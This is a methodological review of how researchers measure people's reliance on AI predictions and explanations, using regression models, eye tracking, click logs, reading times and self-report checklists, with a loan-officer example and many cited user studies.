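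The weights of the prediction and the explanation are hard to estimate separately when the two disagree only occasionally. If they agree on 95% of files, and each points to "yes" half the time, their correlation is 0.9. The standard errors of their weights are then about 2.3 times as large as they would be if the two were uncorrelated, so the researcher would need about five times as many decisions to reach the same precision. Researchers can separate the two more efficiently by varying the explanation's content while holding the prediction fixed than by collecting more ordinary files.

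The file and the prediction overlap too, because the model computed the prediction from the file. The researcher also needs to measure how strongly the file favors a "yes" or a "no", and the best source is usually the decisions of people who saw no AI output. If 27% of unaided officers say "yes" to an application, the log-odds of a "yes" are −1.0, which matches the file in the first two rows of the table. If the measure leaves out facts that affect both the officer's decision and the model's prediction, the regression will attribute the influence of those facts to the prediction.

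### Inferring reliance when nobody records an initial decision

Tejeda and colleagues (2022) used unaided decisions to estimate how often people switch to an AI's answer in a one-step procedure. Sixty people each classified 256 distorted photographs into 16 categories, 192 of them with AI help and 64 without. From the unaided answers, the researchers estimated each person's ability and each image's difficulty, and from these the chance *q* that a person would have chosen the AI's answer anyway. They assumed that people keep an answer that matches the AI's, and otherwise switch to it with probability *α*. So:

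chance of choosing the AI's answer = *q* + (1 − *q*)*α*

If people choose the AI's answer 40% of the time without help and 70% of the time with help, *α* is (0.7 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or 0.5.

The estimated *α* was higher when people were unsure of their own answer, when the AI was confident, and when the AI was more accurate overall. In a separate two-step experiment with 75 people, the researchers could observe switching directly. It followed the same pattern, though the exact rates differed. This is good evidence that the method works for this task. However, participants learned the right answer after every image, which gave them an unusually good chance to work out when to trust the AI.

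The estimate depends on the assumption that a person's wrong answers are spread evenly over the 15 wrong categories. For an image that 40% of people get right, each wrong category should then attract 4% of them. Suppose the image shows a dog that looks like a cat, and 30% of unaided people call it a cat, as does the AI. People who ignored the AI would still match its answer 30% of the time, and the formula would give an *α* of 0.27 for images like this one.

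The AI showed participants category labels shaded by their probability, with no explanation, so *α* measures the combined influence of the labels and their shading. A researcher could add explanations for a randomly chosen half of the participants and compare *α* between the two groups.

### How people combine their own judgement with the AI's

In *Will You Accept the AI Recommendation?*, Wang, Lu and Yin (2022) tried to model how people decide whether to accept an AI's recommendation. They showed 404 people an AI's prediction and confidence and asked them to predict whether 40 loan applicants would default. Another 211 people had judged loans without help, and the researchers used their answers to estimate what an average person would think of each application.

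The models assume that a person first estimates how good it would be to accept or reject the AI's prediction, then chooses with some randomness. They differ in how the person combines her own confidence with the AI's. If both put the chance of default at 60%, averaging gives 60%, while treating the two estimates as independent evidence and applying Bayes' rule gives 69%. The best-fitting model first moves both estimates towards 50%, then combines them by Bayes' rule.

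If a person and the AI both base their opinions on the same two missed payments, it is a mistake for the person to treat the AI's opinion as independent evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* calls this mistake *correlation neglect* and shows that it can cause additional information to make a person's decisions worse.

Models that left out the person's own judgement predicted acceptance of the AI's advice less well than a plain logistic regression on the loan's features and the AI's prediction and confidence. When that judgement was added to both parts of the model, the best models only matched the regression on average. The result supports the idea that people weigh the advice against their own view, but gives little reason to prefer this account of how they do it.

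The researchers also varied the stakes. Everyone earned ten points for a right answer, but some people lost five points for a wrong one and others lost twenty. With only two options, a person who wants the most points should accept any prediction she thinks is more than 50% likely to be right, whatever the penalty. In the fitted model, people facing the larger penalty had less belief in the AI and relied more on their own judgement. The researchers assigned the penalties at random, so the stakes probably changed behaviour, but the conclusion that they did so by lowering belief in the AI depends on the model being right.

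Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked why people respond too little to an AI's advice. In their fact-checking experiment, participants gave appropriate weight to the AI's assessment but too much to their own. According to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an earlier study by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz found instead that radiologists gave the AI too little weight and overlooked how much its information overlapped with their own.

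Overweighting one's own view and underweighting the AI's call for different remedies, but yes-or-no decisions may not distinguish them. An officer who gives her own view 1.5 times its proper weight and the AI's view its proper weight will choose the same answers as one who weights her own view properly and gives the AI's two-thirds of its proper weight. The fact-checkers reported probabilities, which do differ between the two cases. Agarwal and colleagues also needed data from people with and without the AI, and had to assume that everyone combined their own view with the AI's by the same rule.

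A single weight can be the wrong way to describe how people use an algorithm's prediction. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, people predicted demand for 20 products and tended to average their own prediction with an algorithm's, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. They would have done better to start from the algorithm's prediction and adjust it only for facts the algorithm lacked. Telling them which features the algorithm used reduced their error by 25%, because they became better at choosing how to deviate from its prediction. Such an explanation might reduce error without changing the average weight people put on the prediction.

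### Explanations that change the weight of the facts

The three-weight regression treats the explanation as additional evidence for "yes" or "no". But an explanation that lists missed payments first may lead the officer to take missed payments more seriously. The regression would then show a larger weight on missed payments, and the weight on the explanation itself could be zero.

Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, found that feature-based explanations changed both how much weight people gave to the available information and what they believed matters. They compared people who had no AI, people who saw only its predictions and people who also saw the explanations. In one study, 607 laypeople played investment games, and in the other, 153 property experts estimated the asking prices of German apartments. People learned more readily from explanations that confirmed what they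 already thought. A model that treats each file separately will miss any learning that carries over to later files.

Li, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Decoding AI's Nudge*, built their model around these shifts. They asked people to judge from six facts whether a patient had diabetes. The 53 people without AI help supplied a starting set of weights for the facts. The model then represents each kind of help as a change to those weights:

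- **Prediction and confidence shown at once.** All the weights shift towards or away from the AI's answer, and shift further when the AI is more confident.
- **Prediction shown after an initial decision.** The shift can differ depending on whether the AI agreed with the person.
- **Explanation without a prediction.** The model splits the facts into the two that the explanation highlights and the four that it doesn't. A number between 0 and 1 gives the share of influence that goes to the highlighted pair.

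About 50 people received each kind of help, and each judged 30 patients. The researchers fitted the model to half of each person's decisions and tested it on the other half. In the table, lower error is better, and guessing 50% every time would give an error of 0.69.

| Help received | Error, feature-weight model | Error, logistic regression | Decisions predicted, feature-weight model | Decisions predicted, logistic regression |
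|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction at once | 0.435 | 0.522 | 80.0% | 75.3% |
| Prediction after initial decision | 0.413 | 0.446 | 82.5% | 80.9% |
| Explanation only | 0.563 | 0.549 | 71.5% | 72.8% |

The model did clearly better than regression when people saw a prediction immediately, but slightly worse on these two measures when they saw an explanation. So the idea that highlighting shifts influence to the highlighted facts has the least support in the explanation condition, where it matters most. No group saw an explanation and a prediction together, so the experiment can't show how people divide their reliance between them.

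Li and colleagues also compared people by their scores on a short test of reflective thinking. Highlighting influenced intuitive thinkers more than moderately reflective ones. The difference between intuitive and reflective thinkers was not statistically significant, although the paper's introduction describes the contrast as being between those two groups.

A successor in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) combines the elements in one model. It is a small neural network trained on the decisions of 272 people, who judged a person's income, whether a person would reoffend, or whether a text was biased or toxic. Its inputs were the case, the AI's prediction, the explanation, and the product of the case and the explanation, which allows the model to reflect how highlighting a fact changes its influence. For some participants,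 the researchers randomly hid or exaggerated the contributions of some features in the explanations, which weakened the usual link between explanation and prediction.

The network predicted between 65% and 79% of decisions, depending on the task. These figures don't show how much the explanation contributed. Measuring that would require comparing the network's predictions with and without the explanation as an input. A neural network also has no single weight for the explanation.

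Newer work models how people read explanations. *CoAX* (Lim, 2026) represents the reasoning strategies people use with feature-based explanations as step-by-step cognitive models. These matched people's answers better than standard machine-learning models did. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) takes a similar approach to explanations that use weighted factors and decision trees. Participants in both studies had to predict what the AI would decide. A person could do that perfectly and still ignore the AI when making their own decision.

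People also differ in how much weight they give an explanation. If half of a bank's officers give it a weight of 0.8 and the rest ignore it, a regression with one shared weight will estimate a value near 0.4, which matches none of the officers. *Mix and Match* addresses this by sorting people into several types, each with its own way of responding to AI help.

### Mediation analysis

*Mediation analysis* is used to estimate how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. For example, an explanation might help an officer understand the AI, which might lead her to follow its advice. If *a* is the effect of the explanation on understanding and *b* is the effect of understanding on the outcome, the *indirect effect* is *a* × *b*. The rest of the total effect is the *direct effect*.

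*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) uses mediation analysis to study written explanations that a language model produced for charts of an AI's reasoning. Among 128 people, the explanations had an indirect effect on trust of 0.239 (95% confidence interval 0.115 to 0.380) through how well people felt they understood. The direct effect was 0.016, indistinguishable from zero. Nearly all of the gain in trust therefore seems to have come with a feeling of understanding. But people only rated their trust, so the result doesn't show whether anyone decided differently.

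Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, extends the chain to reliance, using a survey of 342 people in South Korea who rated an AI system they had used. Explainability was associated with understanding (standardized coefficient 0.349), understanding with trust (0.388), trust with a belief that one's trust was well judged (0.631), and that belief with reliance (0.600). Multiplying the four coefficients gives about 0.05, so someone who rated explainability one standard deviation higher would report only about a twentieth of a standard deviation more reliance through this chain. These are correlations between answers on one questionnaire, and Rehman states that the survey can't establish causes.

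*Personalized to Persuade* (2026), which measured an actual decision, varied how warm a chatbot was and how far it tailored its advice to the context. Trust in the chatbot's competence was associated with people's decisions (*p* = 0.04), but neither warmth nor tailoring had a significant indirect effect on decisions through trust. The experiment didn't vary explanations, so it is only a reason not to assume that a rise in trust will change behaviour.

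The main problem with mediation analysis is that understanding isn't randomly assigned, even when explanations are. Suppose a list of features raises the share of loan officers who understand the AI from 40% to 60%. Officers who understand it follow 80% of its predictions, and the others follow 60%. The estimated indirect effect is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percentage points. But experienced officers may find the list easier to understand and also agree with the AI more often because they know lending. Understanding might then have no effect on decisions, and the true indirect effect would be zero.

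To observe the indirect effect, a researcher would need to see what an officer does when the list is on her screen but her understanding is what it would have been without the list. No experiment can set up that combination. A researcher can get closer by changing understanding separately, for instance by training a random half of the officers to read the list, though training may also change their confidence or effort.

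### What accurate prediction proves about causes

A model can predict a decision without identifying its cause. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) describes a person's response to advice by what she would decide if the AI recommended "yes", "no" or nothing. With two possible decisions in each case, there are eight patterns of response. If a loan officer refuses a loan after the AI predicts "will default", her refusal fits four of these patterns, and even a model that predicts it perfectly doesn't show which of the four is hers.

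Comparing models with and without the explanation gives limited evidence of whether officers used it. Officers may be using the explanation even if leaving it out makes the forecasts no worse, because the AI's prediction carries much of the same information. Including the explanation can also improve the forecasts when officers never looked at it, because it may reflect facts in the file that the researcher measured badly.

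Researchers can also model the same behaviour from quite different premises. Wang and colleagues assume that people weigh costs and benefits, while *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* starts from the idea that emotions such as trust often drive reliance. To choose between the models, researchers need to test them in a situation where they predict different decisions.

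A stronger test is to change the explanation and see whether decisions change as the model predicts. Li and Yin used their network to design explanations that would push people towards chosen answers, such as guessing high incomes for men and low incomes for women. The AI's predictions stayed the same, and the altered explanations still had to support them overall, so only the emphasis on different features could change. In three of the four tasks, people who saw the altered explanations made significantly more biased decisions on at least one measure than people who saw ordinary explanations from SHAP or similar methods. They did not rate the explanations as less transparent or useful.

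This is good evidence that the content of the explanations affected decisions. Other explanations, designed to improve accuracy, did so in three of the four tasks, but the researchers recruited the participants for these explanations in a later round, which weakens the comparison. Neither result shows that people reason the way the network computes.

Agarwal and colleagues show that accuracy can be predicted closely without modelling how people reason. They measured how often people classified a statement correctly at each level of AI confidence, and used only those rates to forecast accuracy under five ways of dividing the work between people and the AI. In a second experiment, accuracy was within 1.6 percentage points of every forecast. The forecasts would have been just as accurate if people had overrated themselves, distrusted the AI or stopped trying, so the researchers needed a separate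 analysis of reported probabilities to find out which was happening.

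## Recording what people look at, open and spend time on

Researchers can use regression to estimate, from the loan officer's decisions, how much weight she gave the list of features. They can also record what she does while deciding. An eye tracker might record that she looked at the list for three seconds, and the bank's software might record that she opened the bank statements and spent forty seconds on the file. These records show which information reached her, but not how she used it.

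### What gaze, clicks and time record

An eye tracker films a person's eyes and calculates where she is looking. It records *fixations*, the moments when her eyes stop moving and hold one spot in sharp focus. The researcher divides the screen into regions, then counts the fixations in each region or adds up how long they lasted.

The choice of regions limits what a researcher can conclude. If one region covers both "will default" and the list beneath it, the researcher can't tell which one the officer was looking at. Large regions also get more gaze by chance, and long text takes longer to read whether or not it is useful.

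Clicks are easier to record than gaze. If the interface hides the explanation until someone asks for it, the system can log each time they open it. Time is even easier to record, but the interval between the AI's output and the final decision also includes reading the prediction, rereading the file and interruptions such as phone calls.

| Record | What it captures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
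| Gaze | Which region she looked at, and for how long | Whether she understood or believed what she saw |
| Clicks | Which elements she opened | Whether she read them |
| Time | How long she took | Which element she spent the time on |

These records are more useful for ruling out an effect than for establishing one. If the officer never saw the list for an application, its content can't have affected that decision directly. If she saw it, she may have disagreed with it or found that it confirmed what she had already decided. Explanations can still affect her when the records show that she didn't look at the list for that application. A closed panel labelled "Reasons" may reassure her, a list she read earlier may have taught her something about lending, and she may notice a red highlight without looking straight at it.

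Click records are more informative alongside a randomised comparison. Suppose that adding a closed panel of reasons raises refusals from 60% to 66%, and that officers open it on 20% of files. If the panel works only when someone opens it, refusals on those files must have risen by 30 percentage points. If that seems implausibly large, the panel probably also affects decisions when it stays closed.

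### Explanations behind a click

*Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology* (2024) describes the online experiment that most clearly separates prediction from explanation. Thirty-two pathology professionals searched 48 tissue images for dividing cells, first alone and then, at least three months later, with an AI that drew boxes around likely candidates. They could switch the boxes on and off, and right-click a box to open a card with a heatmap, confidence scores, a chart of possible cell stages and similar examples.

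The researchers left out three participants who hardly used the AI. On average, the other 29 switched on the boxes for 99.2% of the images but opened the card for only 14.5% of the AI's recommendations. The cards stayed open for an average of 4.3 seconds. Fourteen people never opened a card, and four opened more than half.

These participants still relied on the AI, correcting about 78% of their initial mistakes when the AI was right. Most of those corrections probably came from the boxes alone, unless people opened the cards mainly when a recommendation surprised them. The fourteen people who opened no cards may have relied on the predictions, but they can't have used the content of any explanation.

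People sometimes open most of the explanations available to them. In *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019), 24 users of a tutoring system opened the explanation for an average of 75% of the hints they received, with individual rates from 25% to 100%. A low opening rate in one system is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low in another.

### Links to evidence

Language models often give a link to a source beside an answer, and a click on the link shows that someone wanted to inspect the evidence. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people each answer eight hard factual questions with help from a fictional model that was right half the time. They varied whether the model's answer came with an explanation (a paragraph of supporting details) and whether it came with three links.

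People opened at least one link in 25.8% of the cases that had links. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened any and 45 opened at least one every time. The table shows how often their final answers were right.

| | No links shown | Links shown, none opened | Links shown and opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 72.7% | 74.8% | 81.7% |
| Model wrong | 19.5% | 24.2% | 37.0% |

People who opened links were more accurate, but careful people may both check more sources and answer more accurately anyway. The researchers randomised only whether links appeared, and people chose whether to open them. When the model was wrong, showing links raised average accuracy from 19.5% to about 27.4%, including people who didn't open them.

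If links helped only when someone opened them, this gain of 8 points came entirely from the quarter of cases with a click. Accuracy in those cases would have risen by about 32 points, from 5% to 37%. People who check sources would probably have been right more than 5% of the time even without links, so the links may also have affected people who didn't open them. The estimate is too rough to settle this. Some participants' comments suggest that unopened links lowered accuracy, because they wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, which should have led them to accept more wrong answers.

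The paragraphs of supporting details made people accept more wrong answers. When answers had no links, the paragraphs raised agreement from 67.2% to 78.2% when the model was right and from 78.2% to 82.8% when it was wrong. People also opened links slightly less often when they had a paragraph to read, though the difference was borderline significant (*p* = 0.086). An explanation may therefore reduce people's use of evidence, and a researcher who recorded only agreement would miss this.

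People may check sources more diligently when they know someone is watching. In an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people thought aloud while they used ChatGPT, and the rate of clicking on sources was 63.8%. That study also used different tasks, which may have affected the rate.

Clicks can also understate checking, because many interfaces show a preview when the cursor rests on a link. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people hovered over about 22% of ChatGPT's references and clicked on about 12%, the highest rates of the systems tested. Satisfaction was nevertheless high. *Seeing to Think?* (2026) compared several ways of displaying sources and also found far more hovering than clicking, with an average of less than one click per round in every design.

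### Logs from deployed systems

Outside experiments, people seem to open evidence even less often. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) studied searches that produced an AI Overview, Google's generated summary of an answer. People clicked a source cited in the summary on only 1% of visits to these results pages. The data came from 900 US adults who had agreed to share their browsing activity in March 2025 (Pew Research Center, 2025). They made 68,879 searches, and 12,593 of them produced a summary (TechSpot, *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%*).

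Many of these searchers may not have been making a decision, or may not have cared enough about it to check the answer. The summary also mixes the answer with its supporting details, so researchers can't tell from the log which of the two satisfied the reader.

*CAIA in Practice* (2026) logged the activity of 31 counsellors as they answered clients' messages with the help of an AI system. They opened its panels and two standard tools 1,128 times, including 190 times for suggested methods and 36 for annotations. These counts show which functions counsellors opened, but not whether a counsellor who opened a suggestion considered the reasons for it.

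Neither log records the explanation separately from the prediction, and no published study seems to include a log from a deployed system that records them separately. A bank could produce one by recording when its officers open the prediction and when they open the list of features. But if officers now see the list automatically, requiring a click to see it would probably reduce its use.

### Gaze in a simulated intensive-care ward

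In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) studied 19 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis, using a mannequin, a vital-signs monitor and a paper chart, and prescribed fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure. A large screen then showed an AI recommendation with four explanations, and the doctor confirmed or changed the doses.

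The researchers invented the recommendations. Four were safe, and two called for extreme over- or underdosing. The explanations covered how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, the predicted change in mortality, the five most important features and the three most influential training examples.

The doctors wore glasses with one camera facing the room and two facing their eyes. Printed tags, similar to QR codes, helped software locate objects in the video, and the researchers drew a region around each object and each explanation. They also moved the explanations between corners of the screen from one patient to the next, in case people tend to look at a particular corner.

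| Average number of fixations | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Whole AI screen | 704 | 962 |
| Explanations | 75 | 94 |

Doctors looked at the screen significantly more when the advice was unsafe (*p* = 0.002), but they did not look significantly more at the explanations. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that doctors did not turn to the explanations for help when the advice was dangerous. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because fixations on the explanations rose by a quarter and the researchers acknowledge that their sample was too small to detect a difference of this kind. Each patient's explanations were also identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so doctors had less reason to study them than if bad advice had come with a visibly bad explanation.

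Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how much they looked at them. Doctors rated the training examples lowest, at 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4, but looked at them the most of the four explanations relative to their size, 6.1 times as much as chance would predict, compared with 3.3 times for the feature list. The training examples involved more text, so doctors may have looked at them longer simply because they took longer to read. In the same group's 2023 prescribing experiment, usefulness ratings also did not correspond to how much the explanations influenced doctors.

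The 19 doctors were half of the 38 in the full experiment, which Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) describe in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. The glasses failed to produce usable data for the other 19. All 38 said whether they would stop the AI's recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out automatically. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe recommendations because it also counts cases where doctors didn't stop the recommendation but asked for a senior opinion.

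After unsafe advice, the doctors with gaze data did not look back at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin significantly more than after safe advice. They had already examined the patient and chosen a dose, so they may have recognised an extreme recommendation by comparing it with their own dose. Every doctor saw explanations with every recommendation, so Festor and colleagues can't say how many unsafe recommendations the doctors would have stopped without explanations.

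### Explanations that redirect attention

An explanation can also change how people look at the item they are judging. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), 30 people inspected moulds for faults with an AI that either gave only its decision or also highlighted the suspected fault. When the highlight was in the right place, people looked at the fault in 93.9% of trials, compared with 74.9% without highlighting. When the AI reported a fault that did not exist, highlighting cut the time they spent inspecting the rest of the mould from 3.9 to 2.1 seconds.

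A highlight can influence a decision even if the person has no opinion about the AI's reasons, because it draws her attention to some evidence and away from the rest. This helps when the highlight is right, but she may miss a fault that the AI overlooked if she searches less elsewhere.

Redirecting people's attention doesn't always change their decisions. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) asked 16 hospital staff to accept or decline six AI suggestions for changing a shift plan, once with brief explanations such as "reduction of overstaffing" and once without. Twelve were ward managers or their assistants.

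| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of gaze on the advice (median) | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Share of gaze on the shift plan (median) | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Suggestions accepted, out of six (mean) | 4.44 | 4.50 |

Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that explanations reduced the need to check the plan. But the advice and its explanation shared one region of the screen, so staff may have looked there longer only because there was more text. They spent about 162 seconds looking at the three regions with or without explanations, so more time reading one part left less for the others. Explanations may also have increased acceptance in some cases and reduced it in others, which the average number of accepted suggestions would not show.

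### Reading time and a hidden instruction

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner and colleagues had expected participants to read the explanations carefully. They analysed data from 283 people, who predicted in two steps whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. One group saw no explanation, and the others saw one as highlights in the data table, as a bar chart or as text.

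People spent less than five seconds on the second step in 44.8% of cases. The paper describes this as time spent on the explanation, but the figure probably includes the 72 people who had no explanation to read, because the median time across all final decisions was only 5.9 seconds.

A statistical model estimated that people who saw highlights took 1.9 times as long as people who saw no explanation. Those who saw a bar chart took 3.2 times as long, and those who saw text took 4.0 times as long. People took about half as long when the AI agreed with their first choice as when it disagreed.

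The researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation for the bar-chart and text groups, who took part in a second round. The instruction was to choose the wrong answer for that student, against both the data and the AI's prediction. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% did not follow it.

This student was the easiest of the 15 cases. Everyone's first choice was right and the AI agreed with it, so people had little reason to read further. The result shows that most people don't read every explanation in full, but it is much weaker evidence of what they do when the AI contradicts them. Some may have read the instruction, taken it for a mistake and kept the right answer. Putting the instruction in a case where the AI disagreed with people would have been a more informative test.

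People did not make better decisions when they read for longer. Final accuracy was 75.1% when they took less than two seconds and 66.8% when they took more than twenty. But people spent less time when the AI agreed with them, and those cases were easier to get right. If people's errors and the AI's were independent, first choices would be right about 84% of the time when the AI agreed with them. When the AI disagreed, the switching rates in the experiment imply that final choices would be right about 55% of the time. Quick decisions would therefore look more accurate even if careful reading helped.

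Spillner and colleagues also modelled what made people switch when the AI disagreed with them. Participants switched in 42.9% of these cases. The rate was 48% when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong. Participants were less likely to switch when they had taken longer over their first choice, but the time they spent on the AI's output had no significant effect.

The format of the explanation mattered more. Among people with no experience of AI, the odds of switching were about 6.5 times as high with text as with no explanation, though the plausible range is 2 to 22. For people with experience, the statistical model gives a ratio of only about 1.8. Inexperienced people who saw text switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong, so the text persuaded them without helping them tell good advice from bad. The text and bar-chart groups also used a different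 AI from the other two groups, which may explain some of the difference.

### Is a glance enough?

The sample explanation in the student experiment is about 270 words long, which would take most people about a minute to read. Someone who decides after a few seconds can't have weighed all of its reasons, and may have responded only to the prediction or to the impressive length of the text.

But people can use an explanation without reading all of it. Participants who saw highlights had just studied the same table without them, so they could learn what they needed almost at once from a red highlight beside an unpaid tuition bill. A loan officer who has seen hundreds of feature lists knows where to look and may read "missed payments" in under a second, while a newcomer would need longer to find the same words. No single time limit can therefore separate people who used an explanation from people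 who ignored it.

Spillner and colleagues report that people were right 72.3% of the time after seeing the AI's output, up from 65.5% before. They infer that people must have got helpful information from the predictions and explanations even at a glance. But the AI was right about 73% of the time, so its predictions alone could have produced this gain.

Kim and colleagues' experiment provides better evidence that people take in details. Three of its wrong answers had explanations that contradicted themselves. One put Brazil's share of South America's population at more than two-thirds, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with these three answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. Some people had evidently read closely enough to notice the contradictions, although most still accepted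 the answers, and the questions differed in other ways too.

A researcher could test whether a brief look at an explanation is enough to influence a decision by randomly varying the explanation's content and recording how long people look at it. If people who look for only two seconds still respond to the content, two seconds is long enough for it to matter. If the content also affects how long people look, the researcher would need to compare everyone who saw each version, not just the quick readers.

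## Asking people which information they used

The loan officer may be able to say whether she found the list of features convincing, which gaze and click records can't show. She is also the only source for influences that were never on the screen, such as a similar applicant she turned down last year. But her answer is only her own account of the decision, and she may not know what she would have decided without the list.

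### Four ways of asking

Suppose the officer refuses a loan after seeing the file, the prediction "will default" and the list. A researcher can give her a *checklist* and ask her to tick everything she based the decision on. In a *ranking*, she puts the same items in order of importance, and in a *rating*, she gives a score, for example from 1 to 7 for how useful the list was. The researcher can also have her *think aloud*, saying what goes through her mind while she decides.

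A participant may tick an item because it settled her decision or only because she glanced at it. If she ranks the items, one has to come last even if they all mattered. She may rate the list highly only because it was clear or because she agreed with it. Thinking aloud captures her reasons in the order they occur to her, but the recordings take a long time to analyse, and having to talk may change how she decides.

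The officer can honestly tick the list because it confirmed a decision she had already made, so a tick doesn't show that the list influenced her. Asking her whether she would have approved the loan without the list doesn't solve the problem, because she would have to guess about a decision she never faced.

### A checklist after every decision

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) used a checklist in an experiment on fact-checking. They recruited 208 people online and showed each of them eight claims, for example that a scone can provide a third of a person's recommended daily calories. Participants saw an AI's verdict of true or false, its certainty as a percentage, and a text labelled as its explanation. They could also click on two boxes to read the source passages behind the verdict. The AI was right about four claims and wrong about four. In each set of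 four, its certainty was above 50% for two claims and below 50% for the other two.

The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups. Seventy participants read *uncertainty explanations*, which described the parts of the passages that made the AI more or less certain. Another 69 read *verdict explanations*, which used the passages to justify the verdict. The other 69 were a control group and read one sentence restating the verdict and the certainty in place of an explanation.

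Participants had up to five minutes per claim to choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. They then ticked the sources they had based the decision on, and could tick more than one.

| Source ticked, as a share of decisions | All | Uncertainty explanation | Verdict explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 67.8% | 64.8% | 71.0% | 67.8% |
| AI's explanation | 51.8% | 59.5% | 61.4% | 34.4% |
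| AI's verdict | 41.1% | 40.0% | 45.8% | 37.5% |
| AI's certainty | 31.0% | 27.1% | 31.0% | 34.8% |
| Own knowledge | 20.3% | 19.6% | 15.8% | 25.5% |

People ticked evidence more often than anything else. They ticked it significantly more often than the explanation in every group except the one given uncertainty explanations.

People with real explanations ticked "explanation" far more often than the control group, but they didn't make noticeably different decisions. They used the AI's prediction 51.8% of the time with uncertainty explanations and 57.8% with verdict explanations, compared with 54.2% in the control group (*p* = 0.16). Across all groups, participants used 73.4% of right predictions and 35.7% of wrong ones, and explanations did not significantly change that gap. The test result implies a standard error of about three percentage points for the difference between two groups, so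 the experiment could have missed an effect of several points.

Explanations did change how much people read. In the control group, 83% opened all of the evidence, compared with 55% of those given uncertainty explanations and 57% of those given verdict explanations. The explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading without changing the result. A list of features might likewise save a loan officer time without affecting whom she lends to. But an officer who reads less of the file is less likely to notice if the list is misleading. In this experiment, people with explanations did not accept significantly more wrong predictions.

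Even with explanations, people in Warren and colleagues' experiment opened much more evidence than people in Kim and colleagues' experiment, who clicked a link in only about a quarter of cases. Warren and colleagues put short passages on the same screen as the verdict, which made them easier to check than an outside website.

### What a tick means

In the control group, people ticked "explanation" for 34% of decisions, although the text they saw gave no reasons. For one claim it read, in full, "The AI system has judged this claim to be False, with 31% certainty." Someone who relied on the verdict or the certainty could reasonably tick the box, since the sentence contained both. A tick beside "explanation" therefore doesn't prove that a person used a reason.

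The control group can serve as a baseline. If the label would attract 34% of people in any group, the content of the real explanations accounts for only 25 to 27 points of the 59% to 61% in the other two groups. The overall figure of 51.8% is hard to interpret because it combines people who had a real explanation with people who had none.

Ratings had a similar problem. People in the control group rated the usefulness of the "explanation" at 5.16 out of 7 when the AI was right and 4.24 when it was wrong. The AI gave no reasons in either case, so they were probably rating its verdict.

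All three groups ticked evidence about equally often, though the control group opened more of it. One reason may be that people gave the same tick whether they had read one passage or two. Control participants must also have opened evidence without ticking it in at least 15% of their decisions, because they opened at least one passage in at least 83% and ticked evidence in only 68%. They may have found it unhelpful or forgotten it.

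The instructions may also have affected the answers. The instructions appear in Sun (2026), *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis by one of the researchers that includes a later version of the study. Participants read that they should try to disregard what they already knew, so the 20.3% for own knowledge is probably too low. They also read that checking a claim typically requires evidence and that they should assume the passages were reasonably reliable. Both statements may have encouraged them to tick "evidence".

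Sun also reports that people used the AI's prediction in 50% of decisions where they ticked evidence and 64% of those where they didn't. Reading the evidence may have made them more critical, or they may have turned to it because the prediction already looked doubtful. And because they filled in the checklist after deciding, some may have ticked evidence to justify rejecting a prediction.

### How the question changed what people used

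Warren and colleagues first tried a different version of the task, in which people decided whether each claim was true or false, with no time limit. The first three testers focused on the evidence and largely ignored the AI. They didn't need the AI because they could answer the question by reading the passages.

The researchers wanted people to engage with the AI, so they changed the question to a choice between "use AI prediction" and "do more research", and added the five-minute limit. The next two testers paid more attention to the AI. With so few people and two changes made at once, we can't tell whether the new question or the time limit caused this.

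The shares in the table therefore come from a task that the researchers redesigned to draw attention to the AI. A loan officer has to decide whether an applicant will default, which is closer to the original question. With plenty of time, she might rely on the file and ignore the AI, as the first testers did. To find out what officers use at work, a researcher should give them their normal question and time limit, even if they then barely look at the explanation.

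The new question also made it impossible to measure accuracy in the usual way, because doing more research can be sensible even when the AI is right. The experiment therefore can't show which sources helped people judge the claims correctly.

### Trust and reported use

After the eight claims, participants answered ten questions about how much they trusted the AI. Those who trusted it more used its predictions more often (*r* = 0.425). They also ticked the explanation more often (*r* = 0.26) and the evidence less often (*r* = −0.29). This makes sense if people check the evidence when they have doubts. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

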